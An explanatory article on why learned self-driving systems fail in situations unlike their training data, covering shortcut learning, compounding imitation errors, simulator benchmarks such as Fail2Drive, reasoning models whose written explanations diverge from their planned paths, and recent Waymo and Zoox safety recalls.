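# How learned driving systems cope with unexpected situations, and why over-the-air software updates add risk

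## What is a learned driving system, and when is a situation unexpected for it?

A learned driving system is software that steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle and gets much of its behaviour from machine learning. Engineers collect examples of driving and adjust a mathematical model until its outputs resemble the good driving in the examples, instead of writing a rule for every situation. These systems run driverless taxis in several American cities and the supervised driving features of many privately owned cars. They do well in traffic that resembles their examples but can fail when traffic differs from them. Makers can also replace the software wirelessly while the cars are in service, so the situations a car handles badly may change from month to month.

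*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to ALVINN, an early neural network that turned images of the road into steering commands. But for a long time afterwards, companies mostly used machine learning for parts of the driving task. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, used one model to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

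### A ball rolls into the road

Suppose a ball rolls out from between two parked cars on a residential street. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older, modular design, in which a chain of separate programs would deal with the ball. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and a localisation program works out where the car is on its map. A perception program turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, including a small round object twelve metres ahead, moving left to right. A prediction program forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. A planning program picks a path and a speed, and a control program converts them into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

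*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same event to show that a good driver who sees the ball expects a child to follow, and slows before any child is visible. A prediction program that only forecasts the objects on its list cannot do this, because the child is not yet on the list. It forecasts that the ball will be across the lane in two seconds, so the car need only ease off slightly. Engineers could add a rule for balls, and another for dogs trailing a lead, but they could never write a rule for every such case. Information is also lost when one program passes its results to the next. If perception has no category for balls and labels this one "small debris", planning cannot tell that it was a ball.

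An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a single trained network. The network takes in sensor data, the car's speed and a route instruction, and outputs a steering command or a planned path. It needs the route instruction because the same view of a junction can call for a left turn or a right one. The network's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine what it does with any given image. In training, a program compares the network's output with what the driver in the example did, and adjusts all the weights together to shrink the difference. Engineers don't have to define a category for balls, because training favours weights that produce slowing if drivers in the examples slowed for them. But when hardly any of the examples contain a ball, training does little to make the network treat one differently from a blown carrier bag.

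*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two main ways to train such a network, and Nebot and Berrio Perez say developers use them in sequence. First the network learns to copy competent human drivers. This makes it good at common situations but weak at those missing from the recordings. Developers then have it practise rare or dangerous scenes, largely in simulation, and reward outcomes such as wider safety margins.

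The two designs differ less than the marketing suggests. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's FSD V12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network. Waymo describes a hybrid in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component fuses the sensor data into objects, a second interprets the scene with the help of a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text), and a third combines the two to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. Training signals run back through all three. As Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, "end-to-end" is a training strategy, and a network with distinct modules can still use it. The modules let engineers inspect intermediate results, such as whether the ball is on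 the object list. Waymo also runs a separate check on every path that the model proposes, and told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing the purer design.

Waymo's vision-language component is meant to handle cases like the ball. Waymo's own example is a burning vehicle beside an open lane, where the car has room to drive on but should turn round because of the fire. Recognising this may not change how the car drives, however. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on rare scenes. Each model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and the study compared the actions in that text with the path the model then produced. Depending on the model, the two disagreed in 50 to 97 per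 cent of scenes, and where they disagreed the text was usually right. Waymo's system was not among the ten, but a model can evidently write the correct sentence about a child and still fail to brake.

### Who must cope, and under what conditions

When the software makes a mistake, it matters a great deal whether a person is supposed to be watching. The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the software steers, brakes or accelerates while a human remains responsible and must supervise. At Levels 3 to 5, the hardware and software together do the whole driving task and are called an automated driving system. A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the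 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable, stopped state in which a crash is less likely.

Whether a system counts as driver assistance or as an automated driving system depends on the role its design gives the human, not on how well it drives. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can steer, brake and choose lanes all the way to a destination, but it is driver assistance because the person in the driver's seat must be ready to intervene at any moment. Tesla built its robotaxi pilot in Austin on the same architecture. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, makes the same distinction in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires reports of less serious crashes when they involve automated driving systems than when they involve driver assistance.

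Every system below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. One of SAE International's examples is a system that works only on access-controlled freeways with good lane markings, in slow traffic and fair weather. Another is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

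A driving system can meet situations inside its operational design domain that it cannot handle. The standard gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain and cannot find a way round them. The vehicle then uses remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it information or advice without steering it. The ball in our example is a similar case, because a dry residential street at noon may lie well within the approved conditions even if the training data included no rolling balls.

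### Rare, new, or newly combined

The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, that supplied a model's training examples. People don't write it down the way they write down an operational design domain. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a basic difficulty, because engineers conventionally state their assumptions and check them one by one, while a learned system's assumptions are implicit in its architecture and data.

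Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model meets in use and those it was trained on. It can occur even when each scene is familiar, for example if a fleet trained mostly at midday starts driving at school drop-off and pick-up times and meets the same kinds of scenes in different proportions. "Out-of-distribution" is a stronger term that describes an input or situation unlike anything well represented in the training data.

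Most of any driving recording is ordinary. Wagner and colleagues put straight driving and regular turns at about 90 per cent of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used research dataset. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's logs for difficult scenes, such as odd debris, complex roadworks and vehicles cutting in. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 per cent of that, leaving roughly 0.03 per cent of the original miles. This figure depends on the filter and on what the reviewers considered difficult, so it shows how rare such scenes are in the logs but does not measure how often driving is dangerous.

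Engineers tend to call all such scenes edge cases, which runs together three different things.

A rare event is one that people know about but seldom encounter, such as a flock of birds on the road. The training data may include a few examples, and a company can look for more or simulate them, so an event that drivers rarely encounter can still be common in training.

A novel event has no precedent in the data. For example, when a new type of delivery robot first appears on the pavements, old logs contain no examples of it. The system must rely on whatever more general knowledge it has, or drive cautiously.

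The third kind is a familiar event in a new combination. The training data may contain many examples of rain, police officers and red lights, but none of an officer waving traffic through a red light in the rain. If a scene is described by ten features with five possible values each, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, different scenes. A million recordings would leave at least 89 per cent of them unseen, even if every value appeared often. Many of those combinations make no difference to how one should drive, and a good model applies what it learned from the parts. But checking the data one feature at a time would not reveal the missing combinations.

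### The arithmetic of the long tail

The long tail is the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together are common. A simple sum shows why it is so stubborn. Suppose a system mishandles a hundred kinds of event, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. If the kinds do not overlap, their rates add:

100 × (1 / 10,000,000) = 1 / 100,000

Suppose a car mishandles a hundred kinds of situation, each of which occurs on average once in 10 million miles. The car then mishandles something about once in 100,000 miles. If engineers perfectly fix its handling of ten of them, the average distance between failures grows by only about 11,000 miles, to 111,000. To reach one failure in a million miles, they would have to fix ninety.

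A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter one of these events about once a decade, and any particular one about once in a thousand years. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter twenty a week, or eighteen after the ten repairs. This is how Waymo can describe "one in a million events" that its cars deal with every week in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

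The frequencies of rare situations vary more in real driving than in this example. Engineers see the more common kinds in the logs first and fix them first, so early fixes help more than calculated here and later ones help less. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a fix breaks something else.

### What an update can change

An over-the-air update changes a vehicle's software by wireless link, without a workshop visit. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) explains that manufacturers want such updates because they can fix security holes and add features after the sale, at lower cost. Manufacturers can also use them to improve a learned driving system based on how it has driven on the road. Waymo says that an automatic critic flags poor driving in the logs, engineers produce better behaviour to train on, and the retrained system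 goes through simulation and a safety review before the fleet receives it. A release is a numbered version of the driving software, as installed on vehicles.

A release can carry several kinds of change, and they do not act alike.

| What changes | What it is | Possible effect when the ball rolls out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers fitted in training | The car brakes sooner, and may also behave differently in scenes with no ball |
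| Code | Hand-written software around the model, including checks on its plans | A check rejects a path that the old release would have taken |
| Maps | Stored road layout, speed limits, crossings | The car arrives more slowly, because the map now shows a playground |
| Settings | Adjustable values, such as the preferred gap to other objects | The car leaves a wider margin |
| Permitted conditions | The operational design domain, as the software enforces it | The car is on that street at night, where previously it would not have been |

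New weights are the hardest change to reason about, because engineers can't trace their effects the way they can trace what depends on a changed line of code. Ullrich and colleagues note that even fine-tuning, a modest round of extra training, respecifies the model's behaviour and makes earlier validation of it obsolete. The effect of permitting the system to drive in new conditions is easy to miss because the model itself doesn't change, but the maker has created a distribution shift by changing the situations the model encounters.

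A regression is a fault that a new release has in a situation the earlier release handled correctly. In the calculation above, the ten repairs removed one failure per million miles. If the same release fails one time in a hundred when a cyclist passes a parked van, and a car meets this situation every thousand miles, the regression adds ten failures per million miles, ten times as many as the repairs removed. An update can add the most failures in everyday situations because cars meet them so often.

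All of these changes occur during a vehicle's service life, between one release and the next. During a trip, the car constantly takes in new information and its behaviour varies accordingly, but in the process Waymo describes, retraining happens away from the road, before the fleet gets the result. A remote assistant's reply is also an input to a single trip. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the American accident investigator NTSB, describes an incident in which a stopped Waymo car sent a query about a school bus's signals. The next car to meet a school bus starts from the same release, without the reply to that query. A recall, the legal procedure by which a maker reports and remedies a safety defect, may itself be an update. The one Waymo reported in December 2025 consisted of new software for 3,067 vehicles.

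## Why do learned systems fail in situations unlike their training data?

Training reduces an average, and an average can be small while the error in some situations is large. Suppose engineers sort their recordings into kinds of situation. Let p₁ be the share of recordings that show the first kind and e₁ the network's error on it, let p₂ and e₂ be the same for the second kind, and so on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

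average error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

Suppose one recording in 100,000 shows a ball rolling into the road, and the network gets all of these completely wrong, with an error of 1. These recordings add 0.00001 to the average error. If ordinary lane-following makes up 90 per cent of the recordings, cutting the error there from 0.0100 to 0.0099 lowers the average nine times as much as eliminating the error on the ball recordings.

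Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over the recordings. A kind of situation missing from the recordings adds nothing to that average, so training doesn't directly shape how the network behaves there. The network still outputs a path, as it does for any image, but that path depends on weights fitted to other scenes. Two networks with the same average error can therefore produce quite different paths in the same unfamiliar situation.

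Testing on recordings held back from training does not usually expose the problem. Engineers tend to draw those recordings from the same collection as the training data, so situations missing from one are missing from the other. A low test error is therefore good evidence of how the system handles traffic that resembles the collection, but little evidence of how it handles other traffic.

Learned systems don't always fail in unfamiliar situations. A network that had learned to slow for anything solid in its lane would cope with a ball it had never seen. But many other rules fit the training recordings equally well, and training may produce one of those instead.

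### Cues that work until they don't

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For example, suppose every set of roadworks in the training data has a warning sign and a row of cones. The rules "change lane when there is a warning sign" and "change lane when something solid is in the way" then lead to the same actions throughout the recordings, so they have the same average error.

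In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) created conflicts between such rules by removing or swapping parts of standard roadworks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. TransFuser++, a model that uses cameras and lidar, fell from 33 to 0 on a 100-point score when they removed the main warning sign. Another model, PlanT 2.0, fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the big sign standing. PlanT drove as if the lane were clear even though the simulator gives it the exact positions of objects, so failure to detect the obstacle cannot explain the result.

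The car's own motion is another cue of this kind. Over most short stretches of driving, a car keeps doing roughly what it was already doing. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reached competitive scores using only the car's state and route. A planner that uses no information about the road can therefore score respectably in a test on recorded drives.

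### Copying what accompanies the right action

A cue can also be a consequence of the action that the network is supposed to learn. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera view that includes the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking almost always occur together, so a network can achieve a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so this network never starts to brake. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, has to use the sight of a pedestrian as its cue instead, and it drives well.

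More information can make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which two networks of the same design drove in the video game GTA V. One also received the car's recent positions, from which it could infer what the driver had just been doing. It predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and collided about twice as often, 6.49 times against 3.38. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact ratio means little. De Haan and colleagues found the same reversal in a controlled experiment with the game Pong. When they printed the player's previous move in a corner of the screen, the imitator's validation error fell but its score in play got worse.

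Researchers have found several versions of this fault in driving systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists the inertia problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and the copycat problem, in which a network that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. So far, each problem has needed either its own fix or the expensive general one of asking an expert what to do in the situations the network gets into. More recordings of the same sort may not help, because if copying an input reproduces the expert's action exactly, the network can meet the training objective perfectly by copying.

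The fault persists in large recent models. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. When the obstacle was present, 58.1 per cent of the planned paths hit it. Yet a simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal visual representation, so the model had the information but it had too little effect on the plan.

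The model's plan mostly followed the car's recent speed. On 120 clips of real driving, removing the speed history changed the distance the model planned to travel about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. In simulation, Cercola and colleagues also turned a stopped car from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of the model's written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance grew by 41 centimetres when it should have shrunk. On 273 real scenes, the planned distance tracked the car's speed and had no clear relation to the distance of the nearest object ahead. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and the car had no need to brake for them.

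The researchers also let the model replan repeatedly in reconstructions of real drives, since it might still correct itself as it got closer to a hazard. In 24 scenes, a car ahead stopped and only braking could avoid it. The model slowed a little and hit the stopped car in 13 of them. When the researchers fed the obstacle's exact position into the step that generates the path, without changing any weights, the model hit none, so it was able to produce a braking path. This fault rarely appears in ordinary logs because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed. The nuScenes dataset contains only a handful of such frames under a strict filter. All the hazards in the study were synthetic, so it does not show how often the model would crash on a real road.

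### How one mistake leads to the next

Even if a network trained by imitation used all the right cues, one small mistake could still lead to larger ones. If it steers slightly too far left on a bend, the next camera image shows the car off centre. Competent drivers seldom drift like that, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the network is more likely to make a second mistake. That mistake takes the car still further from the situations in the recordings.

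Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. They divide a task into T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the network's average chance of departing from the expert's action, measured in the situations that the expert's own driving produces. A theorem that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier limits the cost of using the network instead of the expert:

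extra cost ≤ εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. A run of 1,000 decisions, which lasts 100 seconds at ten decisions a second, can contain at most 1,000 errors. Under the theorem, then, a network that agrees with the expert 99.9 per cent of the time on the recordings could still be wrong at every step when it drives.

This is a worst case, and only an unusual network would reach it. Such a network always errs on the first decision, never errs on the others while the expert is driving, and can never recover from that first error. Its average error is exactly 0.001 when the expert drives, but it gets all 1,000 decisions wrong when it drives itself. If the chance of error is instead 0.001 at each step, and the car still never recovers from its first mistake, it gets about 368 decisions wrong on average. Real cars recover from most small deviations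 and do much better than in either case.

The remedy is to train on the situations that the network's own driving produces. In the method that Ross and colleagues call DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, engineers first train a network on expert driving and let it drive. They record the situations it gets into and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each. Then they add these answers to the training data, train again and repeat. The limit becomes, roughly,

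extra cost ≤ uεT

where u is the most extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is a small number. With u = 1 and the same ε and T as before, the extra cost is at most about 1, instead of 1,000.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the remedy. In the second formula, ε is the error in situations that the network itself has produced, including awkward ones, so it is harder to reduce to 0.001. Even an expert also cannot restore the original drive after some mistakes, such as a collision. In those cases u can be as large as T, which brings back the original limit.

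### A hundred pairs of routes

Benchmarks that reuse their training scenarios cannot measure how much these weaknesses matter in new situations. Fail2Drive compares each new situation with a familiar one in the same place. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, with an average length of 219 metres. The two routes in each pair have the same road layout, starting positions and destination, and differ in only one thing. For example, a pedestrian steps out in one route and an animal in the other. The new routes cover 17 classes of scenario that standard CARLA lacks, and the rules forbid training on them.

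Seven learned models were tested three times each. The table gives each model's success rate, the percentage of routes it completed successfully. The last row shows a rule-based program for comparison.

| Driver | What it receives | Familiar routes | New routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
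| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object data from the simulator | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | Exact data from the simulator | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% |

The success rates of the seven learned models fell by an average of 15 percentage points, a relative drop of 22.8 per cent. PlanT, which did best on the familiar routes, also had the largest drop.

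The drop varied widely with what the new situation required. Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four strongest learned models, using a score that combines the success rate with CARLA's driving score (a measure of progress with penalties for infractions). The combined score fell by 7.2 per cent when only the look of the pedestrian, vehicle or sign had changed and the right response was still the familiar one of slowing down or stopping. The models did better still at ignoring irrelevant things, such as a crowd standing on the pavement. The score fell by about a third when they had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6 per cent when the situation called for behaviour the training data rarely showed.

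In one of those scenarios, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole carriageway, and the car had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstruction to clear. In the training scenarios, a car could always find a way past. PlanT's score fell by 69.5 per cent. TransFuser++ did best, with a fall of 26.7 per cent, but in one recorded case it detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed.

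In another, a large wall stood across the road, and in four out of five cases it carried a full-size photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and even identified a car in it. The photographs can't fully explain the failures, because the fifth wall was plain brick and a score of 0 means that no model succeeded there either. TransFuser++ also had lidar, which should register a flat surface whatever is printed on it.

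In a third case, pedestrians walked along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of these runs. It can describe its actions in words, and it often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist. The models had learned to follow vehicles, but this behaviour did not generalise to pedestrians.

The rule-based program's performance barely dropped, but PDMLite-F2D received the true state of the simulated world, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle these very scenarios. It was there to show that a driver could complete the routes, so its result does not show that hand-written rules generalise better. PlanT is a more informative comparison. It also received true object positions and still lost nearly a third of its success rate, so better perception alone would not have closed the gap.

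Success rates are safer to rely on here. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), a follow-up that reuses much of the benchmark, criticises how the driving score can rank an agent that forces its way past.

### Does failing in a simulator count?

The CARLA simulator's images look artificial, and its traffic follows a limited set of scripts. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their numbers carry over to real driving. They argue that testing dangerous situations on real roads at this scale would be hazardous and often infeasible, and that pairing the routes isolates the effect of the one thing that changed. They consider robustness in CARLA a "necessary prerequisite" for robustness on the road, but not a sufficient one.

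Pairing answers part of the objection, because odd lighting or crude textures affect both routes in a pair and so are unlikely to explain the difference between them. But it does not correct for narrow training data. These models mostly learned to drive from CARLA's small stock of objects and scenarios, in which roadworks always look much the same. A company's fleet encounters thousands of different roadworks, some with no sign and some with no cones, and a network that relied on either would make errors that training could correct. The size of the drop may therefore reflect CARLA's limits more than the abilities of cars now in service.

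The claim that robustness in CARLA is necessary also goes too far. A network trained on real video might fail there simply because rendered images are unfamiliar to it. Cercola and colleagues had a similar problem with an obstacle detector fitted to Alpamayo's internal representation of CARLA scenes. It stopped working on scenes reconstructed from real footage, and they had to refit it. Fail2Drive does establish that models with good scores on familiar routes can depend on accidental features of their training scenes, and that the usual benchmarks would not have revealed this.

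### What has narrowed the gap

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, applied the remedy for compounding error to SimLingo. They found that collisions caused about 80 per cent of its failures on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of familiar scenarios, and that it came close to colliding far more often than the cars in its training data did. They let it drive in the simulator with an expert program, which had access to the true scene, ready to take over. In some runs, the expert took over once ordinary braking would no longer prevent a crash but another manoeuvre still could. In others, it took over only after a failure, and the researchers worked out what the network should have done in the moments before. The runs produced about 51,000 new training examples.

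On Fail2Drive's new routes, the success rate rose from 55 to 63 per cent, which still left more than a third of them failed. On the familiar routes it rose only from 79.3 to 80.3 per cent, so the relative drop in success from familiar to new routes shrank from 31 to 22 per cent. The retrained model slowed and stopped at blocked roads where SimLingo often drove on, although its extra training had included no such scenario. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it had learned more generally to stop when something blocks its path. They also replaced SimLingo's language model with a newer one, but the two drove about equally well in preliminary tests, so the extra training probably accounts for most of the gain.

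Later results on the same benchmark are considerably better. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ROSE-Drive* that a newer model, BridgeDrive, succeeds on 85 per cent of Fail2Drive's routes, averaged over the familiar and new sets. To reach that average, it must have succeeded on at least 70 per cent of the new routes, even if it succeeded on every familiar one. None of the original seven models exceeded 61.1 per cent.

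Huang and colleagues then added software around the driving models without changing them. A small vision-language model identifies what the scene requires, and separate programs called skills handle tasks such as passing an obstacle or merging. A skill can control the speed while the driving model keeps steering. The skills calculate clearances from the positions of objects and the edges of the road, so an obstacle does not have to look familiar. Before anyone adjusted it for Fail2Drive, the system raised SimLingo's average success rate from 67.2 to 80.0 per cent, and that of another model, AutoMoT, from 64 to 82.

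After revising the skills on Fail2Drive, the researchers reached 96.5 per cent with BridgeDrive. That result no longer cleanly measures performance in unseen situations, but AutoMoT's driving score also rose, from 79 to 92, on routes kept out of the revision. *AutoAgent0* (2026), another system that supervises a driving model as it runs, also improved driving scores more on new routes than on familiar ones, mainly by preventing collisions.

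The learned part is still needed. When Huang and colleagues replaced the driving model with a rule-based planner and kept everything else, success on 62 Bench2Drive routes fell from 97 to 44 per cent. All of these gains were measured in simulation, so the objection to Fail2Drive applies to them too.

More varied training data also help, as the formula for average error would suggest, because they include more kinds of situation. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) compared training sets for a model that predicts how traffic scenes develop. Training on 63,000 scenarios from varied places gave better results on an unfamiliar dataset than training on 200,000 from a single area. That model identifies complex scenes and does not drive, but *Dash2Sim* (2026) found something similar for a planner trained on roadworks reconstructed from dashcam videos.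 The planner's score in simulation rose with the number of cities in the training data, up to all 17.

A developer can also make rare cases more common in training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against simulated traffic that keeps adapting to the policy's current weaknesses. It reports that the policy became better at handling rare dangers it had not seen in training.

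### Models that reason in words

A large model might also use knowledge from outside the driving data. Its training text may mention that children run after balls, even if its driving examples contain no balls. Wagner and colleagues tested whether such models plan better in rare situations, using KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 real scenarios that include accidents, road closures, roadworks and bad weather. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. A path that was safe but ignored the route instruction scored up to 4.

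Most of the reasoning models did better than two conventional end-to-end models, UniAD and DMAD, which averaged 3.29 and 3.52. Alpamayo 2 averaged 5.06, Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 4.69 and OneVL averaged 3.91. The exception was AutoVLA, at 3.13. Even the best score is only middling, and the test is open-loop, meaning that the planned path never changes what happens next, so mistakes could not compound.

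The written reasoning does not seem to have made the difference. These models often fail to do what they write, and Alpamayo 2, the best planner, carried out every action it had stated in only 14 per cent of scenarios. When Wagner and colleagues removed the reasoning from four driving models, average scores changed by 0.16 at most, and three of the four models improved slightly. The team also made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense, but the planned paths remained largely sensible.

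For eight of the ten models tested, a simple program that carried out the actions the model wrote scored higher than the model's own path. The Alpamayo models' paths were instead better than their explanations. Their advantage may come from their training data or design, which the comparison did not control for.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found the same separation with a different method. It tested whether 13 models could identify what was causing the car to act in real scenes, for instance whether it was moving because of a green light. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, skill at answering had no statistical relation to how well they planned. A planner can still use descriptions if its design makes them a direct input. In *HERMES*, Tang, You and colleagues (2026) had a large model describe the hazards in Waymo's recorded long-tail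 scenes in advance, then trained a smaller planner to use those descriptions along with the camera images. They report better plans than recent alternatives.

Alpamayo 1.5 came second on KITScenes LongTail, but it hit 13 of 24 stopped cars in Cercola and colleagues' simulations. A model can plan better than its rivals on average across many kinds of rare scene and still have a serious fault in one of them, and a stationary car in the lane ahead is not especially unusual.

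## Which unexpected situations have driverless cars mishandled on real roads?

Some of the simulated cars never detected the hazard in front of them, while others detected it and kept driving. Driverless cars have done both on public roads. One also stopped after a collision, then started moving again and dragged the injured pedestrian forward.

The best public evidence comes from recall reports, which American law requires a company to file with NHTSA when it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. The company itself writes the report, giving the number of vehicles, a description of the defect, the main dates and the remedy. The form also has a space for the cause, but Waymo, Zoox and Cruise left it blank or marked it as not reported in their reports on chains, floods, freeway roadworks, smoke and the injured pedestrian. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a trained network or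 hand-written code was at fault, or whether the training data lacked the situation.

Descriptions of these incidents usually show where the car's response went wrong. The car may fail to recognise what is in front of it. It may recognise a hazard but give it too little weight against another goal, such as avoiding a different hazard. Or its fallback, which is what it does after something has gone wrong, may itself be unsafe.

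### Smoke, chains and an officer out of sight

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, came upon heavy smoke hiding a fire scene that nobody had yet marked with cones. Quartz (2026) reports that this happened in Las Vegas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and the emergency crew coned off two of the three through lanes.

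Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which makes this a failure of recognition, though the late braking suggests that the car eventually detected something. Zoox's engineers had worked on smoke before, since the company described its July update as improving an existing ability to handle it. But smoke is difficult to recognise correctly. A car that stopped for every plume of steam from a manhole would constantly block traffic, so it has to judge what the smoke might be hiding. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but the wider problem of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews is more common. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) quotes the top American road safety official, who had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of it.

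Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and other ordinary barriers 16 times, without injuring anyone. NHTSA cited seven of these collisions when it investigated in May 2024, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. These are different faults. A thin chain across a driveway may be hard for sensors to pick out. A gate isn't hard to detect, but a system could still treat it as something that will open or that the car can pass. In the report, Waymo doesn't specify how many of the 16 collisions each fault caused.

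Waymo says it had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when the investigation began. It released the key update on 7 November 2024 and finished rolling it out to the whole fleet by 26 December. The last listed collision happened on 11 December, during that rollout. Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

A car can also lose track of something it has already recognised. Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car had a collision. A human driver would normally remember the officer's last signal while the view was blocked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating the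 cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

Zoox had reported a similar weakness a year and a half earlier, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare cases, a Zoox car that was stopped or barely moving could set off again when it no longer detected a person lying on the ground right beside it. Zoox considered this very unlikely at higher speeds. In both recalls, the car needed to keep track of a person it could no longer detect.

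### Water and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

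This is the clearest case of a car that recognised a hazard but gave it too little weight. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous because a driver behind may not stop in time. That may be why Waymo described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, though this is a guess, since Waymo doesn't name a competing goal. Recognition may also have been partly to blame if the car misjudged the depth, since ten centimetres of muddy water can look much like a metre.

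In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into planned roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help the cars handle closures.

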